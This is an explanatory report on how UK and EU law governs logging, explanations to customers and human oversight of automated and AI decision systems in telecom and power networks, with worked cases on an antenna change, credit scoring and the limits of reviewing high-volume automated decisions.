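The UK's Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 set detailed rules for telecom companies. Under regulation 6, a provider must record all access to "security critical functions", including who obtained it, and every case in which someone exceeded their permissions. A function is security critical if its operation is likely to have a material effect on the whole network or service, or on a material part of it. The provider must hold these records securely for at least 13 months.

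The regulation also requires immediate alerts for all manual amendments to security critical functions. Because the requirement covers only manual amendments, it does not require an alert when an AI tool makes the same change under its normal permissions. The access record should still show which account the tool used.

A government code of practice from December 2022 describes how larger providers can comply. Ofcom, the telecom regulator, must take the code into account, but departing from it is not in itself unlawful. The code recommends giving administrators only temporary access, tied to a ticket with a specific purpose. This ticket is the closest thing in these rules to a recorded reason. But a tool that adjusts settings all day might operate under one ticket for its entire deployment. The ticket would then show why the operator uses the tool, but not why the tool made a particular change.

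### Protecting logs against tampering

An intruder who can edit the logs can hide the intrusion, and an employee may be tempted to hide a serious mistake the same way. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 therefore requires companies to protect logs from unauthorised access and changes, and to have redundant logging systems. They must also check that logging still works, independently of the systems being monitored. In the UK, providers must prevent activities that would restrict the monitoring.

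Article 12 of the AI Act has no comparable rule for logs. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it does not mention log files. The ISO/IEC draft standard requires companies to identify what protection the integrity and confidentiality of their logs need, and the CEN draft includes a clause on log protection.

A common way to detect changes to a log is to give each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it. If someone later alters or removes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. However, matching fingerprints do not show that the system recorded everything relevant.

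### A dispute after eight months

The following invented case shows how the regimes differ. At 1.04 a.m. on 3 March 2028, an AI tool changes the antenna angle of a mobile cell to improve coverage in the centre, having forecast low traffic near the edge. In November, a company that supplies personal alarms to elderly people claims that its devices near the edge have been unreliable since that night. The operator blames a faulty model from its supplier, and the supplier blames the operator's traffic data.

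To settle this, an investigator needs the inputs (the traffic data), the model version, and the reason for the change (the forecast and the rule that turned it into an action). The table compares what each regime would have preserved, assuming the cell was in the EU or, for the last row, the UK.

| Regime | What it would have recorded | Does the record still exist? | Inputs | Model version | Reason |
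|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if the tool were high-risk | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, largely as chosen by the provider | Only if someone kept it beyond six months | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| NIS2, Article 21 | Whatever national law and the operator's security measures require | Depends on both | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Regulation 2024/2690, if the tool runs in a commercial cloud | Access to the cloud systems, administrators' actions, changes to critical configuration files | Depends on the period the cloud company chose | No | Possibly, if it logged the software update | No |
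| UK regulations of 2022, if the tool acts through a security critical function | Access to that function and the account used | Yes, for at least 13 months | No | No | No |

Only the UK record is certain to survive, and it contains none of the three facts. It would show that the tool's account had access to the network management system that night. This could rule out an intruder or an engineer using a personal account, but neither side claims that anyone broke in.

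The AI Act offers the best chance of a useful record, but it probably does not apply, because a tool that optimises coverage is not high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. Even if the tool were high-risk, the supplier could have deleted the logs in September. The documentation that the supplier must keep for ten years would describe the versions it had placed on the market, but would not show which one was running at 1.04 a.m.

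The operator may well have more records than the law requires, because engineers often keep traffic statistics and configuration histories for their own work. These could supply some of the inputs, but whether they exist depends on the company's habits. Eight months is also short for a commercial dispute. In England, for example, a customer generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so even the 13-month record could be gone well before the customer sues.

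The example shows a general limit of security logging. A security log records who or what gained access, and often what changed. If software with valid permission makes a bad decision, the log may still look normal.

### When a compliant log cannot support a finding

A log can satisfy a legal recording duty and still lack the fact in dispute, and keeping it for longer would not fix that. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) sets out two conditions a record must meet before it can be used to answer a yes-or-no question about a specific event. It must connect events to the categories the law uses, and it must contain the relationship on which the answer depends, such as which data led to which action.

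One of Janssen's questions is whether a human was able to intervene. An ordinary log shows when the system acted, but not whether anyone had the authority to stop it at that point or how much time they had. In the antenna case, an entry for 1.04 a.m. with no override after it could mean that an engineer saw the change and accepted it, or that nobody was in the control room.

An investigator also needs to know whether the software still had authority when it acted. Suppose that at midnight the operator withdrew the tool's permission to adjust that cell, but the network management system had not yet processed the withdrawal when the tool made a change an hour later. The log would show a successful change by a known account. Without a record of when the permission began and ended, an investigator could not tell that the tool had already lost its authority.

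The problem is harder when several systems act together. In Janssen's example, one AI agent reads confidential documents about a business deal, and another sends messages to a trading desk. Each action is permitted on its own. The rules are broken only if information from the documents reached the traders, and a list of separate actions does not show whether it did. Network automation has the same problem when one supplier's software makes a forecast and another's acts on it. Both suppliers could keep complete logs without anyone recording which forecast led to which change.

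Janssen bases his legal argument on the Act's separate duty of human oversight and does not claim that Article 12 requires these connections. He argues that a company cannot use its log as evidence that oversight was possible if the log does not show whether a human was able to intervene, even if the log is protected against tampering.

The logic is convincing but proves less than it may seem to, because Janssen assumes a basic log that contains only actions, times and permissions. Almost by definition, such a log cannot be used to answer questions about anything else. How often real logs contain so little has to be established empirically, and he accepts that his test would be trivial if they already contained the necessary connections. He has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would judge the same cases. One panel would have a basic log, the second would also have information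 on what led to what, and the third would have legal categories as well. The single-author 2026 report gives no results.

Janssen's test also does not cover explainability. A log that links a forecast to an antenna change would satisfy him on that point, even if nobody could explain why the model made the forecast. A log can also have the right structure but be incomplete or false.

### Cost, confidentiality and privacy

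ISO/IEC notes that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow an AI system down, but how much this matters depends on the system. Suppose that a control loop reviews 10,000 cells every 15 minutes and makes one decision about each, or 960,000 decisions a day. If each log entry takes up 10 kilobytes with its inputs, a year of logs needs about 3.5 terabytes. That fits on a single hard disk, so storage is a weak reason for leaving out the inputs. Logging is harder for software that assesses every call or data packet, because it may make millions of decisions an hour and have only milliseconds for each.

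Confidentiality is a better reason for restraint. A log of how an AI tool writes firewall rules could show an attacker which traffic the tool allows, and detailed records of a model's behaviour may reveal the supplier's trade secrets. VDE explains that, under the international draft, third parties may see logs only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and eventual deletion.

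Privacy matters most for decisions about individual customers and is usually far less of a concern for a mobile cell's traffic totals. A fraud system's inputs may include the numbers someone called and when, and the GDPR does not allow companies to keep identifiable data for longer than they need it. Removing names and numbers reduces the privacy risk, but it may also prevent the company from matching a customer's complaint to the decision about her.

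But some of the missing facts, such as the model version and the threshold that triggered an action, take up only a few bytes and normally identify nobody. An operator could keep these for years and delete the detailed inputs sooner. In the antenna dispute, these records would show which model was running and which rule it applied, but not whether the supplier is right that the traffic data was faulty.

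## Explanations owed to operators and customers

A log is of little use to someone who cannot read it, so EU law also requires companies to explain their automated systems to operators and customers. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the operator how the system works in general. Under the GDPR, a customer can ask why an automated system refused her a contract or cut off her line. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but that right does not cover the safety systems of critical infrastructure.

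### What the provider must tell the operator

From 2 December 2027, providers must make high-risk infrastructure systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. Article 13(3), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, lists what the instructions must contain:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
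- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the operator can expect, and any known circumstances that could reduce them;
- foreseeable situations, including misuse, in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where applicable, any features that help to explain the output, and information for interpreting it;
- when appropriate, the input data the system needs and how well it performs for particular groups of people;
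- changes to the system that the provider had already planned at the first conformity assessment;
- the measures for human oversight;
- the hardware needed, the system's expected lifetime, and its maintenance and updates;
- where relevant, how to handle the logs.

Good instructions for software that detects dangerous overloads in a grid might explain that an alarm means a line is likely to overheat within ten minutes. They might add that the software missed 2% of real overloads in tests and misses more when ice covers the sensors. An engineer who knows this can judge how far to trust the software when it shows no alarm in icy weather.

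Article 13 does not oblige a provider to build a system that gives reasons. The instructions must describe explanatory features only "where applicable". An alarm that shows a line number and a probability could be enough, provided the engineer learns what the probability means and how reliable it is, even if nobody can work out why the software picked that line.

Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, use Jenna Burrell's distinction between three causes of opacity. A system may be opaque because its maker keeps it secret, because the reader lacks technical training, or because it is too complex for anyone to follow. Clear instructions help readers who lack training and force makers to disclose some secrets, but they don't help with a model that even its developers cannot follow.

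An operator that develops a high-risk system for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it has to write the instructions for its own staff. Article 13 applies only to high-risk systems, and most telecom automation is not high-risk. An operator that wants to know how a product that is not high-risk makes decisions must negotiate for that information before buying.

### Why people affected by infrastructure systems get no explanation

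Article 86 gives a person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

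Systems under point 2 of Annex III, the entry for critical infrastructure, are exempt from the duty to explain. They are also exempt from Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The deployer must describe who is likely to be affected, what could harm those people, how staff will oversee the system, and how it will handle complaints, and then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

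Neither article gives a reason for the exemption, but there are reasonable arguments for it. Infrastructure safety systems mostly act on equipment. One decision to disconnect a power line may affect 50,000 households, and a company that had to explain it to each of them would have less time for repairs. A detailed explanation could also show an attacker how to trigger the disconnection. One argument for the exemption from the impact assessment is that Article 9 already requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

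The arguments against exempting critical infrastructure from the AI Act's right to an explanation are stronger, at least for systems that choose whom to cut off. Suppose that software disconnects the same district in every cold spell because its cables are old. A resident who depends on a ventilator at home has good reason to ask why her district is always chosen. The GDPR probably does not help her if the software used only cable measurements, because they are not data about her. She can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, but the Act does not require the company to give her an explanation.

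The legislators could have addressed the practical objections without exempting every infrastructure system. A grid company could publish one explanation for all 50,000 households. Article 86(2) already allows other EU or national law to restrict the right to an explanation, and such laws could protect sensitive details.

Security is an even weaker reason for dropping the impact assessment, because the results go to an authority and not to the public. The provider's risk management cannot fully replace the assessment either, because a company that sells the same software to twenty grids lacks the local operator's knowledge, such as which streets have a dialysis clinic.

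The rules on informing people and on explaining decisions to them are not entirely consistent. Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems to inform people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them, and it has no exemption for infrastructure. If a safety system made a decision about one household, the operator would have to disclose that it used the system but would not have to explain the result.

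### When the GDPR gives a right to human review

The GDPR already applies, and not only to AI. Under Article 22, a company may not subject someone to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
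- she has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent to make an automated decision must let the customer obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, her safeguards depend on that law. If none of these exceptions applies, the decision is unlawful, and she does not need a review to establish that.

Europe's data protection authorities expect the person reviewing an automated decision to have the authority and competence to change it. A company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve each result without looking at it.

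Article 15 also lets a customer ask whether a company made such an automated decision about her. If it did, the company must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the consequences it expects the processing to have for her. The company normally has one month to respond to this request or to one for human review, and can take two more months if the request is complex. That is very slow for someone whose phone has stopped working, though it may be tolerable after a refused contract.

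### When a credit score is itself the decision

Operators often buy credit scores from specialist agencies, which makes it less clear who has to explain a refusal. The agency can argue that it only supplied a number, and the operator can argue that it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21). After a lender turned down a loan application, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

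The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. In the German case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because only the lender would be making a decision, and it would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

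Whether the agency has in effect made the decision depends on how the recipient uses the score. It has if an operator's software rejects every applicant below 400, but not if a clerk weighs the score against payslips and often approves applicants who scored badly. The Court did not set a percentage of decisions that must follow the score, so there will be disputes about the cases in between. The agency may also be unable to tell whether it has made the decision, because only the operator knows how often its staff depart from the score.

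### The refused €10 phone contract

The leading case on what a company must explain arose when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode Austria according to heise online's *ECJ*.

CK took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority, and the case went on to the Federal Administrative Court. That court found that the agency had broken the GDPR because it had neither given her meaningful information about the logic nor adequately explained why it could not. The ruling was final, but CK still did not get a usable explanation, so she turned to the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, and then to the Vienna Administrative Court.

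*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that CK's credit score was good. So the information she had received, which she complained was vague, also did not fit the refusal. She could not tell whether the agency had described something other than the assessment it used or someone had made a mistake.

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union in February 2022, and the Court gave its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), on 27 February 2025. The dispute was over a €10 contract, and the Court of Justice stage alone took three years. Few customers would persist that long, which is a reason to want clear rules that companies follow without being sued.

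Under the ruling, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. A general brochure about credit scoring would therefore not be enough, nor would an account of a method that cannot have produced the result. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an algorithm on its own does not qualify.

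The Court suggested explaining a decision by showing how far different data would have changed the result. An agency might, for example, tell an applicant that it used her age, address and two late payments, and that she would have passed with only one late payment. She can then check whether both payments were late, and she knows what to dispute. The Court said this method may be appropriate but did not make it compulsory in every case.

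A company that explains what would have changed a decision can choose which change to mention, because a model with fifty inputs can usually reach a different result in many ways. It could point to late payments and leave out that a different postcode would also have been enough. Dirutigliano and Baldini raise the deeper problem that these models find correlations, not causes. They give the example of dog ownership, which researchers have found correlates with lower creditworthiness. An agency could truthfully tell an applicant that her dog counted against her, and she still would not know why owning one should matter.

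Before the ruling, it was disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Dirutigliano and Baldini leave that dispute aside but read Articles 13 to 15 as giving mainly a right to information about the process, not to a detailed explanation of the decision. That reading is hard to maintain for Article 15 after the ruling, because describing what the company actually did with a person's data comes close to explaining the decision about her.

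### How courts weigh trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had a commercial reason to disclose little, because its scoring method is its product and a competitor could use a full description to copy it. An Austrian law supported the company's position by excluding access, as a rule, to information whose disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the customer may see.

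This is a sensible compromise because the company that wants to keep the secret no longer judges its own claim. However, Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* expects more work for the authorities and further questions about when and how companies should consult them. The customer also has to wait while the authorities decide, so a company could gain months by claiming secrecy, even if it eventually loses.

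Many disputes should never get that far, because a customer rarely needs the complete formula. She can find out that an agency confused her with a neighbour of the same name just by learning which payment records it used.

### When credit scoring is high-risk

Telecom companies' credit checks also fall under the AI Act. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The European Commission's draft guidelines explicitly include scores that determine access to telecom services. Recital 58 lists these among essential services, along with housing and electricity. A system like the one in CK's case would therefore be high-risk if it uses AI rather than a simple fixed formula. This holds whether the agency or the operator runs it, and even if a clerk makes the final decision.

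The draft leaves out several related systems:

- **Pricing.** Software that only sets a price is outside point 5(b), even if it uses a credit score as an input. If one integrated system assesses creditworthiness and sets the price, it is high-risk.
- **Fraud detection.** A system whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud is exempt, for example one that recognises forged identity documents. The exemption holds even if its output later feeds into a credit score.
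- **Companies.** Point 5(b) covers only the assessment of natural persons. A system that scores a limited company from its balance sheet is not high-risk.

An operator could abuse the pricing exclusion by quoting applicants with poor scores a price they cannot pay, which would keep them out as effectively as a refusal.

The duties in Articles 27 and 86 exempt infrastructure systems but apply in full to other high-risk systems. Once these rules start, even a privately owned telecom company will have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment if it deploys a credit-scoring system, though not for a safety system in its data centre. Since July 2026, the law has allowed the company to reuse or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment when it does this.

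Article 86 applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide a right to an explanation. Article 86 will therefore mainly help when a person had a real part in the decision. If a clerk refuses an applicant after considering the applicant's score and payslips, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply, but Article 86 can still entitle the applicant to learn what role the score played.

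Read literally, Article 86 might give customers no right to an explanation from either company when an operator relies on a credit agency's score. The article covers a decision "taken by the deployer", and the Commission accepts that the agency may be the deployer while the operator makes the decision. The Court closed a similar gap under the GDPR in the SCHUFA case and could do the same here, but no court can do so before the right starts to apply in December 2027.

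### A refusal, a suspension and a slow connection

The rules are easier to compare when applied to decisions that telecom companies make every day.

| Decision | Explanation for the customer | Human review | High-risk AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses a contract because of a credit score | Yes, under the GDPR | Yes, if the company relies on the contract or consent exception | Yes, under point 5(b) |
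| Software suspends a line for suspected fraud | Yes, under the GDPR | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not |
| Software slows all traffic in a crowded cell | General information in the contract | No, only a complaint procedure | No |
| Software slows one customer's connection | General information, and more under the GDPR if the effect is serious | Only if the effect is serious | Probably not |

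If an operator refuses an applicant and relied strongly on an agency's score, she can ask the agency how it used her data. She should also ask the operator, because its own software may have turned the score into a refusal. The contract exception may not cover automated refusals, although companies tend to assume it does. An operator with a few hundred applications a month could have staff check them, so full automation may not be necessary.

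The contract exception fits the suspension better, because a fraudster can run up thousands of euros in charges overnight and a person may be too slow to stop it. The customer from the earlier example, whose line was suspended after forty calls to premium numbers, can still demand that a person review her case. If she asks for the logic, the company has to tell her that the calls triggered the suspension and how it used them to decide, not just give her a fraud score.

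The operator may not want to tell the customer that thirty calls would have gone unnoticed, because fraudsters could use that information. It can make that argument to the authority, but it cannot refuse all explanation on those grounds. A well-run operator would also not take the full month that the GDPR allows. It could have a person check suspensions within hours, which would help the customer more than any description of the model.

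The EU's Open Internet Regulation (2015/2120) applies when software slows everyone's connection in a crowded cell. Article 22 of the GDPR does not, because the software makes no decision about a particular person. The regulation requires internet providers to treat traffic equally but allows reasonable traffic management. Such measures must be transparent, proportionate and based on objective technical differences between types of traffic, not on commercial considerations. Providers may block or slow specific services only as far and for as long as necessary for one of a few purposes, such as preventing imminent congestion.

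Under Article 4 of that regulation, the contract must explain how traffic management could affect service quality and the customer's privacy, what speeds the customer can expect, and what remedies are available if the service falls short. The provider must also publish this information and give customers a simple and efficient way to complain. None of this entitles a customer to know why a particular video froze. The notices that US carriers must send about some blocked calls are closer to individual explanations.

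Under Article 5, a national regulator can require a provider to justify any traffic management measure it has applied. A provider could find this difficult if its software learns by itself which traffic to slow. If nobody at the provider can say how the slowed traffic differs from the rest, the provider can hardly show that the distinction is objective and technical.

Slowing a single customer's connection is a borderline case under Article 22. Suppose software limits her speed because her usage suggests that she is sharing a mobile plan with a whole office. The decision is about her and uses her data. If films just load a little more slowly, the effect is probably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but it could be if the connection is too slow for her to work from home.

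### Changes in the EU and the UK

The EU may soon relax Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as intended to reduce companies' compliance costs. The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and would specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. These GDPR amendments are separate from the AI Act changes that the EU adopted in July 2026.

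That would settle the doubt about automated credit checks in the operators' favour. An applicant could no longer object that the company had enough staff to check her application. She would still have the right to human review afterwards, and that right would matter more.

The position that the member states agreed in the Council on 21 October 2026 would also affect requests for explanations. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a company could treat a request for access as excessive if it can show that the requester has an abusive intention, for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A single question about a credit score would not meet that description.

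The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the European Parliament had not adopted a position by then. Negotiations cannot begin until it does. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy organisation noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament. Article 22 applies in its existing form until Parliament and Council agree on a new one.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A company no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most significant automated decisions. It can usually rely on its legitimate interests, as it can for other processing. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

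The safeguards now apply whichever of these legal grounds the company uses. The company must tell the customer about the decision and enable her to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still apply if a clerk approves every result without reading it. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

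A British customer refused a phone contract will therefore find it harder than before to argue that a computer should not have decided at all, but she can still insist on a human review. She is in a weaker position if the company's explanation is poor. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but do not have to follow them, because both were made after Brexit.

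## Human oversight and the power to override

The GDPR lets a customer demand human review after software has made a decision about her. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the staff who oversee a high-risk system have powers they can use while it is running, but it does not require them to approve each decision. In a large network, software can make almost a million decisions a day, so override mostly means setting limits beforehand, stopping the software or undoing what it did.

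Most telecom automation is probably not high-risk, so Article 14 will not apply to it. The companies that run it can choose their own form of oversight, but their staff, like those of a grid company that must comply with Article 14, can only override a decision they notice in time.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. One such system might be a grid company's AI software that forecasts overloads and can disconnect a power line by itself. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Article 14(4), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, lists what the overseers must be able to do.

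The control-room engineers must be able to understand the software's capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The instructions for use describe the capacities and limitations in general terms, for example that the software misses more overloads when ice covers the sensors. During a shift, the engineers also need to know which sensors are iced up, so the display has to show which ones are.

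Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a weak requirement, because an engineer may know that people trust software too readily and still accept its next forecast without checking it. A provider could do more, for instance by having the engineer enter her own estimate before the software displays its forecast, but Article 14 does not require this.

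The engineers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows 0.93 next to a line, they must know whether this is the probability of an overload within ten minutes or just a score for ranking lines. Article 14 refers to the "available" interpretation tools and methods, so it does not oblige a provider to invent new ones for a model that nobody can interpret.

The fourth ability is to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An engineer disregards a forecast by not acting on it. She overrides a decision by replacing it with another, such as reducing the load on a line instead of disconnecting it. She reverses a disconnection by reconnecting the line, although a factory that lost power may need a day to restart production.

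The words "in any particular situation" suggest that a single switch for the whole system is not enough. With only that switch, an engineer who objects to one disconnection would have to give up the software's protection on every other line.

Finally, the engineers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

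Article 14 requires all these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't oblige anyone to use them. A provider could comply by supplying them all, even if no engineer ever monitored the system. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to do the monitoring.

### What the provider builds and what the deployer staffs

A provider can meet Article 14 by building oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, such as the grid software's stop button. Instead, or in addition, it can identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that two engineers must be on duty during storms.

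The built-in measures can include restrictions on the software itself. In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that Recital 73 calls for constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate, and for the system to respond to its human operator. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) adds that the system should guide people on when and how to intervene.

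Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company can meet some of these requirements and fail others. An engineer who knows the grid but has never practised with the software lacks training. If she has to telephone a manager before reconnecting a line, she lacks authority. In a control room, her authority also depends on the grid's own operating rules. If she watches six other systems at once, she probably lacks support.

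Training may be the most common weakness in telecom companies. Forbes and colleagues complain that operational staff too often do not know how to handle new AI tools and use them "rarely and often poorly". In level 4 networks, where software makes all routine decisions, they also see an ongoing challenge in letting operators intervene appropriately without undermining the network's autonomy. Their white paper gives no measurements, but its contributors include staff of Orange, Vodafone and other network operators, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate their industry's shortcomings.

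The Act sets no minimum number of overseers, no limit on how many systems one person may watch and no maximum shift length. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, but Article 26(1) requires them to follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions require a trained person at the screen day and night, the grid company has to employ about five people to fill that post.

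The provider therefore influences how its customers staff their control rooms. It has a commercial reason to require few staff, because software that needs five extra engineers is hard to sell. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risk, and a market surveillance authority could object that the provider's measures are not, but the law sets no staffing number to support that objection.

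*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that a checklist would be easy to apply but may not achieve the Act's broader goal of reducing risk. Checklists can also become endlessly specific, down to the skills each overseer needs and the longest time she may spend on the task. It is unclear how often a company should repeat the assessment, or whether it should wait for signs that something is wrong.

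Deployers can also become providers. If a grid company buys high-risk software that only recommends disconnections, and then connects it to the switches so that it acts alone, that may count as a substantial modification. Under Article 25, the grid company would then take over the provider's obligations, including the design duties in Article 14. The original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one.

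### Guidance and draft standards

The European Commission has not yet explained in detail what Article 14 requires. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with classification. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the Commission would publish other guidelines on the duties. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so.

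Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), revised a guideline on human oversight on 10 December 2025. The guideline offers practical recommendations until harmonised standards are ready, and AESIA promised to update it once the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus.

AESIA's guideline and VDE's article of February 2026 both refer readers to prEN 18229-1, which was then meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. Part 1 now covers only logging, and CEN has moved oversight to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. The German edition of that draft was published on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. The draft applies to every sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so grid companies and telecom operators that only use such systems are not its main readers.

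The structure of CEN's draft shows an expectation that people will be too slow for some systems. One clause covers the time available for a reaction, and another covers cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A further clause covers overload and conflict. The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has a separate clause on technically preventing the release of unreviewed results only for remote biometric identification.

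The draft also goes beyond the Act's wording on automation bias, with a clause on testing for it as well as one on awareness. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and the transition to a safe state, as separate functions, so a provider that offered only a stop button would have difficulty following the standard. The draft also sets limits on the risk that may remain when a provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer, which could discourage providers from passing on problems they should have solved in the design.

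National standards bodies began voting on an international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), on 24 November 2025. The draft is for organisations of all types and covers an AI system's whole life cycle. Unlike a harmonised European standard, it would not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

### How fast the loops run

Whether a person can override a decision depends first on how quickly the software acts. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for combining radio equipment from different makers, divides radio network control into three kinds of loop. 3GPP, the international body that writes mobile network standards, specifies the radio signal and much of the management above it.

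| Kind of control | Time scale | Typical decision | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time loop | Less than 10 milliseconds | Which phone transmits next | Set rules in advance |
| Near-real-time loop | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Moving a phone to a less busy cell | Set rules in advance, or stop the software afterwards |
| Non-real-time loop | 1 second or more | Changing the goals of the faster loops | Depends on the interval |
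| Management based on periodic traffic reports | Often 15 minutes | Putting a carrier to sleep | Review some decisions |

In the 3GPP standard for 5G, a base station divides time into slots of one millisecond or less and assigns each slot to phones. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a light, and by then at least 250 slots have passed, so no screen or training can make it possible for a person to override individual assignments.

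Slower control loops leave more time for a person to intervene. Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese operator, uses one to save energy in its radio network. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), writing in *6G*, explain that the loop collects performance data and settings every 15 minutes, forecasts traffic, makes a decision for each cell and sends the commands automatically. All six authors work for Rakuten. TM Forum gave the loop a score of 4.0, which corresponds to level 4, but its validation covers the assessment method and the evidence, not how well the network performs.

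### Reviewing 960,000 decisions

Fifteen minutes is ample time to review one decision about one cell. The 10,000-cell loop from the earlier storage estimate, however, makes 960,000 decisions a day. If a person spends 30 seconds on each, the calculation is:

- 960,000 decisions × 30 seconds = 28.8 million seconds;
- 28.8 million seconds ÷ 3,600 = 8,000 hours;
- 8,000 hours ÷ 8 = 1,000 eight-hour shifts, every day.

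About 333 people would have to be at their screens at any moment, each with 30 decisions to review before the next round begins. One person reviewing all the decisions alone would have 0.09 seconds for each. Even 30 seconds per decision is optimistic, since it is barely enough to read a forecast and compare it with the traffic in neighbouring cells.

Most of these decisions will be to change nothing, and an operator could leave them out of the review. If 1% of the decisions change a setting, 9,600 remain, and reviewing them takes 80 hours, or ten shifts. That is possible but expensive for software whose main purpose is to cut costs. The review would also miss a potentially serious error, the decision to keep a carrier in sleep mode when people need it.

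An average also understates the review work on the worst days. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the 30,000 antenna adjustments T-Mobile made during the winter storm of January 2026 would have taken 250 hours. The network needed those adjustments during the storm, when its engineers presumably had other work.

### The forms of override that remain

If people cannot review every change, an operator can still have them approve selected ones, set limits in advance, watch the network with the power to stop the software, or roll changes back. The table compares these options for a loop that runs every 15 minutes.

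| Form | What the person sees | Time to act | What happens to the network | Closest words in Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of selected changes | One proposed change, ideally with its reason | Minutes, or longer if the change can wait | If she refuses, the old setting stays | "disregard" or "override" the output |
| Limits set in advance | Test results and past performance | Days or weeks | The software cannot cross the limit | "intervene in the operation" |
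| Live monitoring with a stop | Totals, trends and alarms | Seconds to minutes | The loop halts, and the last settings or a fallback apply | "interrupt the system" |
| Rollback | A completed change and its effects | Until the harm becomes irreversible | Earlier settings return | "reverse the output" |

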